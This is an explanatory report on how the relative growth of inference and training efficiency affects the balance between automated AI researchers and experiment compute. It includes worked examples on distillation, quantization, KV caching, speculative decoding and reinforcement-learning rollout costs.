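# Inference Efficiency, Training Efficiency and the Balance Between AI Researchers and Their Experiments

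## Two uses of a laboratory's computing power

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, and a program that uses them to turn one piece of text into another. A company first trains the model by feeding it data, comparing its output with a target, adjusting the parameters slightly, and repeating this until the model performs well. The company can then run the model, which is called inference. During inference the parameters stay fixed, and the model produces output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training and inference both require vast amounts of arithmetic, and companies do both on the same sort of specialised chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The computing power these chips provide is called compute.

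Laboratories also use compute for research. Nobody can yet predict from theory which changes to a model's design, data or training method will improve the next model, so laboratories test them. A simple experiment trains a fairly small model twice, once with the change and once without, and compares the results. A more careful one repeats the comparison at several sizes to see whether the benefit survives as models grow. This work costs more than the training runs that end in a product. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, it estimates shares of 23% and 12%. The remainder also covers generating artificial training data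 and training models that are never released, so it is an upper limit on spending for experiments. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, because jobs fail and researchers stop to debug, so their share of the computation performed is probably lower than their share of the spending.

Experiment compute is the computing power used to test research ideas, rather than to train the final model or run automated researchers. An automated researcher is a running copy of an AI model that does research work a human would otherwise do. It thinks by inference, which occupies GPUs. Until recently, the thinking in AI research used almost no chips because laboratories paid people to do it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. (An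 agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, writing code and using tools.) The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers. These agents still need a good deal of steering, and people still choose what to work on, but the cost of running them is already a significant part of a research budget.

That item uses the same stock of chips as the experiments. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its IPO filing that it runs compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads". Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates from the filing that at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use of Claude. Anthropic does not disclose how much of that sum went to experiments and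 how much to running Claude as a researcher. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies record experimentation and internal inference by research agents separately, because a shift towards internal inference could be a sign of automation.

A laboratory cannot always reassign its chips from one week to the next, because large training runs need dedicated reservations and months of planning, but some chips do move quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, and OpenAI reports that within a week other models had taken up about 85% of the GPU allocation that Astra-class reinforcement learning had lost. Those chips moved between training workloads, so this is only indirect evidence that a laboratory could as easily reassign chips from experiments to running AI researchers.

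### Two kinds of efficiency

Inference efficiency is how much work of a fixed quality a model does per unit of computing power, on unchanged hardware. If a model needs an hour on one GPU to find a certain class of bug, and its successor finds them equally well in fifteen minutes on the same GPU, inference efficiency for that work has risen fourfold. Training efficiency is higher when training a model to a fixed level of capability takes less computing power, again on unchanged hardware. If a laboratory can reproduce last year's model with half the GPU-hours, training efficiency has doubled. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define both in nearly the same way, as falls in the compute needed to run or train a system of a given capability.

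Inference efficiency is different from the total compute used for inference. Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* separates the compute needed for a single inference, a technical property of the model, from the compute used for every inference over the model's lifetime, which also depends on how often people use it. A laboratory whose agents come to need a quarter as much compute may well run ten times as many of them and use more compute than before.

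The words "on unchanged hardware" exclude progress in chips. The price of a million tokens can fall because the model needs less computing power, because a new GPU does more arithmetic per dollar, or because the seller accepts a thinner margin, but only the first is inference efficiency. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in the price series it relies on, but attributes most of the fall to software. The distinction matters for the balance between AI researchers and experiments because a better chip usually helps both. A laboratory that doubles its stock of identical GPUs and divides them as before has twice the researchers and twice the experiments, so the balance is unchanged.

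Forethought calls it an efficiency improvement when a new system does about what an old one did with less computing power, and a capability improvement when it does something the old one could not, or does the same things more competently. The two are hard to separate because a laboratory can turn one into the other. A more efficient training method lets it build last year's model with less compute or a better model with the same compute, and developers tend to prefer the better model. After GPT-3.5, OpenAI did some of both, releasing the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo and the more capable GPT-4.

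So a gain in training efficiency need not lower the training bill. It is also hard to convert a more capable model into a number of researchers. In one version of their model, Chan and colleagues treat the effective number of researchers as proportional to such capability gains, but they call the assumption "potentially questionable" and point out that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Counting researchers of a fixed quality avoids this problem, but it leaves out improvements in quality, which may matter a great deal for research.

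### Counting researchers and experiments

With quality fixed, the arithmetic is short. Once automated researchers do nearly all the work, a laboratory's research labor is the compute it spends on running them multiplied by their inference efficiency:

*automated research labor = compute spent on researchers × inference efficiency*

Chan and colleagues use a version of this to estimate how large an AI workforce could be. They estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10 trillion tokens a day. On a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which they count as one researcher-day. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 20 million researchers, and they allow a factor of ten either way. Halving either the compute per token or the tokens per task would double the workforce. They assume that expert-level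 systems will need no more compute to run than today's, and they don't account for the compute available for the researchers' experiments.

The count for experiments has the same form. Take an experiment that trains a model to some fixed level of capability:

*number of experiments = experiment compute × training efficiency*

In an extreme example from Forethought, better algorithms let a laptop train a system the size of GPT-3, a large model from 2020, so every researcher with a laptop could run an experiment of that size. The formula's result depends heavily on the condition "fixed level of capability". If useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, the number a laboratory can run will rise more slowly, or not at all.

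The number of researchers per experiment is the first quantity divided by the second. If the laboratory keeps the same split of compute between its two uses, this ratio grows at the growth rate of inference efficiency minus that of training efficiency. The subtraction is exact only if the rates are continuous or counted in doublings. For example, if inference efficiency rises fourfold a year, which is two doublings, and training efficiency rises twofold, which is one, the number of researchers per experiment doubles every year.

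Much of the existing modelling assumes that inference efficiency and training efficiency improve at the same rate. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of AI researchers as *AK/c*, where *K* is inference compute, *c* is the compute that one copy needs and *A* is the quality of the laboratory's algorithms. This is the identity for research labor in different notation. But *A* also represents progress in training, so the two efficiencies must rise together in their model. Forethought also uses equal rates, having chosen a rate between a slower estimate for training and a faster one for running models. When the rates are equal, the numbers of researchers and experiments grow in proportion, so a laboratory that starts with enough experiments per researcher continues to have enough.

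### A hypothetical laboratory

This example uses invented numbers that are easy to follow. A laboratory has 100 units of compute, with 20 for automated researchers and 80 for experiments. It never changes the split or buys more chips. At the start, one unit runs either one researcher or one experiment a month. Inference efficiency quadruples each year, and training efficiency doubles.

| | Researchers | Experiments a month | Experiments per researcher |
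|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| After one year | 80 | 160 | 2 |
| After two years | 320 | 320 | 1 |

After two years the laboratory has 16 times as many researchers and runs 4 times as many experiments, so each researcher has a quarter as many experiments as at the start. If the laboratory still learned as much from each experiment, it would be learning four times as fast as at the start, which is less than the sixteenfold growth in researchers.

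The laboratory could move compute from researchers to experiments. To restore four experiments per researcher after two years, it would have to give about 6 units to researchers and 94 to experiments, enough for about 94 researchers and 376 experiments a month. It would lose more than two thirds of its researchers and increase its experiments by less than a fifth. The gain is small because experiments already used most of the compute. Even with every unit on experiments, the laboratory could run only 400 a month.

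A laboratory that started from the opposite split, with 80 units for researchers and 20 for experiments, would have far more room to shift computing power to experiments. If it left the split alone, its experiments per researcher would still fall to a quarter of their initial level in two years, because the rate of decline depends on the two efficiencies. The initial split determines how many experiments each researcher starts with and how much a reallocation can recover.

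### What the evidence has to answer

Whether this arithmetic applies to a real laboratory depends on three questions. The first is whether methods that reduce the computing power needed to run a model also reduce the amount needed for experiments. Engineers make inference more efficient by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation), storing a model's numbers with fewer bits (quantization), and improving the software and hardware that let a model answer many requests at once (serving). The example assumes that these methods do not affect the 80 units of experiments, which benefit only from the slower rise in training efficiency. But an experiment may include a lot of inference, as when a model generates the attempts from which it then learns, or when researchers test what a trained model can do. Faster serving would then reduce the computing power needed for part of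 the experiment, and the gap would be narrower than the difference between the two headline rates.

Another question is whether inference efficiency is rising faster than training efficiency. Chan and colleagues say only that it may be. A comparison needs both rates over the same period, at a fixed quality, with the effect of hardware removed, and most published series don't meet all of these conditions. The size of any gap also matters. If it were one doubling a year, as in the example, the number of experiments per researcher would halve every year, but if it were a tenth of that, halving would take a decade.

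It is unclear whether a shortage of experiments per researcher would slow research, and by how much. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint on faster progress. OpenAI likewise calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease. However, researchers with fewer experiments can choose each one more carefully, catch bugs before it starts, stop it early, and learn more from the result.

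There is some direct evidence that inference can replace some experiment compute, at least for one model on one set of tasks. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments, ran the model Opus 5.0 at three levels of reasoning effort, and in a fourth setting that kept it working between experiments until it had generated 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. The model's score rose with the amount of inference it used. In the fourth setting, it often wrote down numerical predictions before seeing the results and listed the conditions under which it would stop an experiment early. How much experiment compute inference can replace is a central issue in the debate over a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software on a fixed stock of hardware.

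## What distillation, quantization and faster serving save: engineering experiments

Most tests of distillation, quantization and faster serving measure tokens per second or memory saved, but the number of automated researchers depends on how much work the chips finish. A model that generates tokens twice as fast but needs twice as many for each task does no more research per chip than before.

### Distillation

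At each step, a language model produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After the words "the capital of Australia is", it might give 0.7 to "Canberra", 0.2 to "Sydney" and almost nothing to "banana". Ordinary training adjusts the model's parameters to make the token that actually came next in some text more probable. Distillation instead adjusts a smaller model (the student) until its probabilities come close to those a larger model (the teacher) gives for the same text. The student thus gets information about all the alternatives, for example that "Sydney" is a far better wrong answer than "banana". In a simpler version, the teacher only writes text, and the student trains on it as ordinary data.

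DistilBERT, from 2019, is an early example of distillation. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the language model BERT, with 40% fewer parameters, and that training it took only 3% of the computing power used to train BERT. Distillation can therefore make training more efficient as well as inference, although the 3% doesn't include training the teacher.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple ran the largest controlled study of distillation. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, they trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts a student's error, to within about 1%, from its size, the amount of text it trains on and the teacher's error. A teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's error, so a small teacher trained for a long time can do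 as well as a large one. A better teacher helps up to a point, after which the student can no longer imitate it and gets worse.

Distillation gets a small model to a given quality sooner, but it doesn't raise the best quality the model can reach. With enough data and computing power, ordinary training produces a small model just as good as a distilled one, because the model's size limits both.

Many laboratories now use a newer form, on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each token the student chose. *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) fits similar laws to this method. Adding the teacher's benchmark score to a formula based on the two models' sizes halved the error when predicting results for model sizes not used in the fit.

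### When distillation pays for itself

Busbridge and colleagues split the cost of distillation into training the student, running the teacher over the student's training text, and training the teacher. A common approximation is that a model performs two arithmetic operations per parameter to process a token and six to train on it. The costs of making a student from an existing teacher are then:

*training the student = 6 × student parameters × training tokens*

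*running the teacher = 2 × teacher parameters × training tokens*

Suppose a laboratory distils a model with 100 billion parameters into one with 10 billion, using 200 billion tokens. Training the student takes 1.2 × 10²² operations and running the teacher takes 4 × 10²², for a total of 5.2 × 10²². Each generated token then takes 20 billion operations instead of 200 billion, a saving of 180 billion, so distillation breaks even after about 290 billion generated tokens.

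Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher-day, so this is about 580,000 days of automated research. A small group might never use the student that much, but OpenAI would break even in about 42 minutes at the 10 trillion tokens a day that Chan and colleagues estimate for it.

The calculation assumes that the student does the same work as the teacher with the same number of tokens. If it needed five times as many tokens per task, the laboratory would have to replace about 520 billion of the teacher's tokens to break even. If it needed ten times as many, there would be no saving. For a large laboratory, then, the student's quality matters much more than the cost of generating its training data with the teacher.

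This comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher because the laboratory has the teacher either way. That compute does count if the laboratory wants only a small model and has no teacher yet. Busbridge and colleagues find that training a teacher for a single student always gives a worse student than using the same total compute for ordinary training. Reusing the teacher's outputs for several students can change this. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026), which measures the energy used by whole distillation pipelines, calculates how many students are needed to break even by dividing the one-off energy used to produce the teacher's outputs by the energy each student saves compared with ordinary training. If producing the outputs takes 100 units and each student saves 20, the project breaks even with the fifth student. It takes more small students than large ones to break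 even because each small student saves less energy.

Distillation can greatly reduce the cost of running a model for a narrow job. *SAGE* (2026) describes an automated judge for a search service, where the teacher costs about 92 times as much to run as the student distilled from it. Research is much broader and usually involves long reasoning, which increases the compute needed to run the student. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had one teacher answer the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off, and trained students on each set of answers. Reasoning answers were 5 to 20 times longer than direct ones, so a developer could instead have used the compute for a larger student that answers directly. At equal compute, reasoning was among the best choices only for open-ended tasks and students with at least 7 billion parameters. Training on a mixture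 with 25–50% reasoning data achieved most of the accuracy gain with much less compute.

### Quantization

A GPU keeps a model's parameters in memory and must move them to its arithmetic units to use them. To generate one token for one user, a standard model needs all its parameters but uses each for only one multiplication and one addition, so moving them takes much longer than the arithmetic. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 15 GiB (a GiB is slightly more than a gigabyte) at 16 bits per parameter, the usual precision. If a GPU's memory delivers 2 terabytes a second, moving this much takes about 8 milliseconds, so the model can generate at most 125 tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic is. With 4 bits per parameter, the transfer would take about 2 milliseconds.

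Quantization to 4 bits works by rounding the parameters. Most methods divide them into groups, often of 128, and store one scale per group. Four bits can distinguish 16 values. With a scale of 0.1, these could run from −0.8 to 0.7, so a parameter of 0.337 is stored as the integer 3 and read back as 0.3. Two widely used methods, GPTQ and AWQ, reduce the harm from rounding. GPTQ chooses the rounded values so that each layer's output stays close to the original, and AWQ protects the parameters that affect the output most. Both work on a finished model and need only a small sample of text. The common 4-bit formats reduce memory traffic by shrinking the parameters, but they don't speed up the arithmetic, which the chip still does in 16 bits. Many 8-bit formats also round the intermediate results, which does speed up the arithmetic.

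Quantization usually reduces quality only slightly on short tasks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding Meets Quantization*, tested the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on school mathematics problems. It solved 91.1% at 16 bits, 90.6% at 8 bits and 89.3% at 4 bits. On short programming problems, its score fell from 78.7% at 16 bits to 74.4% at 8 bits and 75.0% at 4 bits. The 8-billion-parameter version lost 8.5 points on programming at 4 bits, but an extra mathematical step before rounding recovered more than half of that loss.

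Reasoning models are harder to judge because rounding can change how long they reason. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), Lian, Krichene and colleagues tested models from the open Qwen3 and Phi-4 families on six reasoning benchmarks. The Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters averaged 74.8% at 16 bits and between 74.1% and 77.3% at 4 bits. Each benchmark had at most 100 questions, so this spread could easily be noise. But the model generated 4–14% more reasoning tokens at 4 bits than at 16 bits when quantized with GPTQ, AWQ and a similar method.

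Longer reasoning can use up much of the saving from quantization. The 4-bit software that Lian and colleagues used generated tokens only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the 16-bit version, even though it cut parameter storage fourfold. Quantization made a smaller Qwen3 model slightly slower on one set of reasoning problems, which took 292 seconds at 4 bits and 285 seconds at 16 bits. In a separate test on an Nvidia H100 GPU, making the reasoning 10% longer reduced the number of requests completed per second by about 15%, because each request occupied the chip's memory for longer.

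Quantizing below 4 bits can severely reduce accuracy. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that 4-bit versions made with GPTQ and AWQ stayed close to the original in accuracy and reasoning length. At 3 bits with AWQ, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 85.6% to 47.0%, and the reasoning became 4.5 times as long. These effects were smaller with larger models and with other quantization methods.

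This matters for growth rates because a laboratory can go from 16 bits to 4 only once, halving the storage twice. Another halving would mean 2 bits, and simple rounding already causes problems at 3. Training may allow some further progress. In Lian and colleagues' tests, a 3-bit model trained with the rounding in place averaged 68%, compared with 73% for the original and 65% for the best version without such training. Distillation can also recover lost accuracy, with the original model as the teacher and its 4-bit copy as the student. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that this brings models in Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, back to nearly their 16-bit accuracy. According to *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), the format uses about 1.8 times less memory than 8 bits and can speed up generation two to three times in practice.

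Agents give quantization errors more chances to do damage, because each step depends on the ones before. Lian and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of tool use over several turns, with GPTQ:

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 16 | 52.1% | 6,556 |
| | 4 | 50.9% | 7,425 |
| | 3 | 31.4% | 7,455 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 16 | 55.9% | 5,351 |
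| | 4 | 54.1% | 5,488 |
| | 3 | 47.3% | 6,611 |

The larger model lost 8.6 points at 3 bits. With the same method, it had lost an average of only 0.1 points on the six reasoning benchmarks, so a laboratory that checked only those would have missed the problem.

Even 4 bits may be too few for some agents. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites an earlier study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit quantization lowered performance by 1–3% on planning workflows and using tools, but by 10–15% on realistic applications. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues gave coding agents competition problems and let them run and revise their programs. They found no statistically significant loss at 4 bits, but their test was too small to rule one out. The largest agent solved 13.9% of the problems at 16 bits and about 11% at 4 bits,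 so it may have lost a fifth of its successes. The smallest agent's total hardly changed at 4 bits with AWQ, but the number of problems it solved without running its code fell from 17 to none.

### Batching and the attention cache

Quantization makes each transfer of the parameters smaller. With batching, the chip moves the parameters once and uses them to generate the next token for many requests. Up to a point, extra requests add almost no time. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSpec*, timed the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100 GPU and found that this point comes at about 256 requests. Beyond it, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck in the layers that hold most of the parameters, and their running time grows in proportion to the batch size. Batching doesn't alter the model, so in principle it doesn't reduce quality, although each user may wait longer.

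The chip often runs out of memory long before it reaches 256 requests. To generate a token, a model uses information about all the earlier tokens, through a mechanism called attention. Recomputing this information at every step would be very wasteful, so the server stores it in an attention cache, usually called the KV cache (for "keys and values"). The cache grows by 128 KiB per token for Llama 3.1 8B and 320 KiB for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, according to Liu and colleagues.

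These sizes matter for agents, which accumulate long histories of files, commands and results. *TraceLab* (2026) examined real sessions with coding agents, probably the closest public counterpart to automated researchers. In the median call, the model had about 119,000 tokens of history, received 875 new ones and generated 214. At 128 KiB per token, the history takes up 14.5 GiB, about as much as the parameters of the 8-billion-parameter Llama. An H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold the model and at most four such sessions. Many newer models store less per token, so more sessions would fit.

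Storing the cache between calls greatly reduces computation. With the history in memory, the server processes 875 input tokens in the median call instead of almost 120,000. *TraceLab* found that the server could reuse stored history for 95.7% of input overall, but this rate depends heavily on the kind of traffic. In an older set of records that *DualMap* (2026) uses, it was 59% for agents and tools and 40% for conversations. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most requests could reuse either nearly all of their input or nearly none. It also describes how sending related requests to the machine that holds their history increases reuse but can overload that machine while others sit idle.

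Because the cache limits the size of the batch, compressing it can increase throughput. Some methods discard tokens that the model has hardly used, and others replace blocks of text with short summaries or store the cache in fewer bits. In *LongFlow*, Su, Tian and colleagues (2026) report up to 11.8 times the throughput after compressing the cache by 80%, with little loss of accuracy. This is the best result from a test of their own method, and such results don't always carry over to harder tasks. *AbridgeKV* (2026) reports that an earlier method, LightThinker, scored 10 points below the full cache on long competition problems, even after retraining. The paper's new method recovers the loss by changing three design choices.

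*Hold Onto That Thought* (2025) found that very small caches can make a model reason for longer, as low-bit quantization does. Discarding tokens also has a risk of its own, because text that has hardly mattered so far may become critical later, as the survey *From Long Context to Selective Memory* (2026) points out. Research agents seem especially exposed, since a setting read in a configuration file on the first day could explain a failed experiment on the third.

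### Speculative decoding

When the batch is small, the chip's arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Speculative decoding puts them to use. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass. It can do this because once tokens are written, their probabilities can be calculated at the same time. If the large model accepts three drafted tokens, it also adds one of its own, so the chip produces four tokens while moving the large model's parameters only once. If the large model rejects a token, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft.

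Accepting and rejecting drafted tokens can leave the large model's output probabilities unchanged. Suppose the only possible tokens are A and B. The small model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B 0.2, while the large model gives each 0.5. The small model drafts A too often, so the procedure accepts A with a probability of only 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. A therefore appears in 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 of all cases. The procedure always accepts B, which the small model drafts in 0.2 of cases. In the remaining 0.3, it rejects A and outputs B instead. B therefore appears in 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 of cases, which matches its probability under the large model.

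The same procedure works for any number of tokens. Suppose the small model drafts a token to which it gives probability *q* and the large model gives probability *p*. The procedure accepts the token with probability *p/q*, or always if *p* is larger than *q*. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens for which *p* exceeds *q*, in proportion to the difference. Rejections remove the excess probability from tokens the small model drafts too often, and replacements give it to those drafted too rarely, so each token is produced with probability *p*. A poor draft model therefore wastes time but doesn't change the output probabilities.

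*Lossless but Not Free* (2026) describes an implementation built from scratch that passed statistical tests of this property. When the model always picked its most probable token, the output was identical bit for bit. In large serving systems, the output can still differ slightly because GPUs round numbers differently depending on how they group the work. Liu and colleagues also saw such differences without speculative decoding when they changed only the batch size.

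How much time the method saves depends on how often the large model accepts a drafted token (*α*), how many tokens the small model drafts at once (*k*), and how long the small model takes per token relative to the large one (*c*):

*speedup = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) / ((1 − α)(kc + 1))*

The expected speedup is the expected number of tokens per round, (1 − *αᵏ⁺¹*)/(1 − *α*), divided by the time a round takes, *kc* + 1, measured in passes of the large model. Here *α* is the acceptance rate, *k* is the number of drafted tokens, and *c* is the time to draft one token as a fraction of a large-model pass. On school mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues found an acceptance rate of 75% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 81% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, each with a suitable draft model. The values of *c* were about 12.5% for Llama 3 and 37.5% for Qwen3. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives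 a speedup of about 2.0 for Llama 3 and 1.4 for Qwen3. Qwen3 gains less, despite accepting more drafts, because drafting takes up more of its time.

The formula assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than generating one, but this stops being true as the batch grows. On an H100, Liu and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.73 for Llama 3.1 8B with one request and 1.21 with 128. For long reasoning at medium batch sizes, the best method achieved speedups of 1.64 to 1.80 on Qwen3 8B. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (Kong, 2026) explains the same decline with a model of server load.

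Wang and colleagues got a worse result with a coding agent. Speculative decoding made it more than 2.5 times as fast with one request, but slower than ordinary generation when the batch size exceeded 32. Liu and colleagues still found a gain at a batch size of 128 with the usual form of the method. A high rejection rate probably doesn't explain the difference, since the large model rejected about half the drafts in Wang and colleagues' test and slightly more than half in one of Liu and colleagues' tests, which still showed a gain. The chips may explain part of the difference, since Wang and colleagues took their layer timings on an A100, which has less spare arithmetic capacity than an H100.

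Agents repeat themselves, for example when they edit a file they have already read, so a server can draft by copying earlier text instead of using a small model. Wang and colleagues' own method copies only from earlier steps of the same kind, such as earlier reasoning or earlier tool calls. The large model rejected 26% of its drafts, and generation was up to 2.02 times as fast as usual.

### Whether the savings multiply

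Zhang and colleagues found that the speed gains from quantization and speculative decoding overlap. If running a model at 4 bits tripled its speed and speculative decoding alone doubled it, using both would give less than a sixfold gain. They used EAGLE-2, a form of speculative decoding that drafts a branching tree of possible continuations, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on an A100. At 16 bits, checking 60 drafted tokens took less than 1.2 times as long as generating one token. At 4 bits, it took 1.8 times as long. Speculative decoding checks tokens while the processor would otherwise be waiting for the model's parameters, and quantization shortens that wait, so less of the checking fits into it.

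On the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, one A100 generated 35 tokens a second without speculative decoding. EAGLE-2 raised this to 63 with a large tree of draft tokens and 75 with a smaller one. A redesigned version, which uses a medium-sized model to reduce the tree to a single sequence before the large model checks it, reached 98 tokens a second, or 2.78 times the original speed. The redesign therefore recovered much of the lost gain. However, these tests served one request at a time, and a busy server would have less idle time for speculative decoding to use.

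Distillation is in one respect easier to combine with the other methods, because a smaller model needs less memory and arithmetic. But small models tend to lose more accuracy at low precision, as Lian and colleagues' results show, and they gain less from a separate draft model. A laboratory that has already distilled its model will therefore probably see smaller gains from the other methods than those published for large models.

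Long research sessions change which savings matter. With four sessions of 119,000 tokens each, the H100 has to move 15 GiB of parameters and 58 GiB of attention cache to generate one new token in each session. Storing the parameters in 4 bits would reduce this total by only about 14%, compared with about 70% for a single short request. Halving the cache would reduce it by 40%. The published savings from 4-bit parameters mostly come from short histories, so they would overstate the gain for an agent with a long history.

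Speculative decoding keeps its value better in large batches when histories are long. The requests in a batch share the parameters, but each has its own cache, so adding requests doesn't reduce the cache data moved per token, while checking several drafted tokens at once does. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) notes that with long histories, memory remains the bottleneck even in large batches. *QuantSpec* (2025) combines speculative decoding with a cache stored in fewer bits and measured a speedup of about 1.6 times with 8,000 tokens of history and up to 2.5 times with 128,000. On summaries, where the whole text matters, it lost much less information than methods that use only part of the cache.

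Reusing the stored history, or cache, is probably the largest saving for agents, but it depends on how quickly they work. *CacheWise* (2026), which studied users of the coding agent Claude Code, found that the cache grows with every turn and stays in memory for the whole session. In *TraceLab*'s records, most failures to reuse the cache occurred when a person took so long to reply that the server had deleted it. An automated researcher waits for experiments instead of people. If a training run takes six hours, the laboratory can keep the cache in memory all that time, move it to slower storage and back, or delete it and process the 119,000 tokens again when the results arrive.

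## How much of a research experiment is itself inference

In the example of the laboratory with 20 units of compute for researchers and 80 for experiments, more efficient inference did not change the compute each experiment needed. This is true of only some experiments, because many consist largely of running a model. Most experiments fall into four kinds: pretraining runs, in which a model learns from a large, fixed body of text; reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts at tasks; the generation of synthetic training data; and the evaluation of trained models.

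### Pretraining, synthetic data and evaluation

A pretraining run generates no text, because the model only predicts each next token in text that already exists. Researchers can also compare two pretraining methods without generating much text. For example, the AI developer Reflection judged changes to pretraining mainly by the model's prediction error on text it had not trained on (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026).

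Evaluation's share of compute varies widely between projects. *GameSmith* (2026), which trained models by having them play games against themselves, used 380 of its 9,800 main GPU-hours for evaluation, or about 4%. In *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of small language models, the final evaluation took about 13% of the first 577 GPU-hours. The share was about 44% in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), which trained existing models to make fewer errors when completing code. Its training runs were short, and the team completed 427 evaluation jobs and 35 training runs. Some evaluations only score existing text, so these figures are upper limits on the share used to generate text during evaluation.

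Generating training data can take more compute than training on it. *It's All Training* (2026) used language models to turn 58,698 Wikipedia articles into almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. The project used 10,804 GPU-hours for generation, 4,936 for training and 71 for evaluation. If generation had taken a quarter as many GPU-hours, the project's total would have been about half as large. But a laboratory generates such a dataset once and can then use it in many experiments. In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), producing the tasks and their environments took about 3,500 GPU-hours, compared with 61,000 for the experiments that used them.

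### A reinforcement-learning step

A reinforcement-learning run repeats three steps. First, the model generates rollouts, which are attempts at a batch of tasks. A program then scores them, for example by checking a mathematical answer or running tests on code. Finally, the training software updates the model to make the better attempts more likely and sends the new parameters to the machines that generate the next rollouts.

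A common method, GRPO, compares each rollout with the others for the same task. Suppose a model attempts a problem eight times, and two attempts succeed and score 1 while the rest score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each failure about −0.6. The update makes the tokens in the successes more probable and those in the failures less probable. If all eight attempts succeed, or all fail, every weight is zero, and the compute used to generate them contributes nothing to the model's learning.

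Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on it, so rollouts account for only about a quarter of a step's arithmetic. Their share of the time is much larger because, as *SortedRL* (2026) notes, memory bandwidth limits their speed, as it does in ordinary serving, but during the update the chip can process all the tokens of a rollout together. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's peak arithmetic and pretraining 15–35%. The share of time is a better guide to cost than the share of arithmetic, because a laboratory pays for a chip whether or not its arithmetic units are busy.

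The measured share of time spent on rollouts ranges from about half to more than nine tenths. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, found that rollouts took 49% of an average step with fairly short answers and 58% with long reasoning. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and *SRT* (2026) reports an average of 65% across four training algorithms.

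Longer rollouts usually raise inference's share. In *Jet-RL* (2026), it passed 70% when the limit was above 8,000 tokens per rollout. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model at a limit of 16,000 tokens, and more than 95% at limits of 32,000 or more. Other factors matter too, since *SortedRL* reports 70% at a limit of 16,000.

These figures mostly describe systems that finish a batch of rollouts before they update the model. Large runs often do both at once on separate GPUs, and the split between the GPUs then shows how much of the compute goes to rollouts. Reflection used up to 8,576 GPUs for rollouts and 1,920 for training, so rollouts took 82% of them. The smaller run in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) used 16 for rollouts and 8 for training.

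*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open family of models, states that one 7-billion-parameter model used about 14 times as much compute for inference as for training. This ratio counts only the time the training machines were busy. The developers assigned seven machines to rollouts, which are inference, and two to training, and the training machines were idle about three quarters of the time. Rollouts took 78% of the machines reserved.

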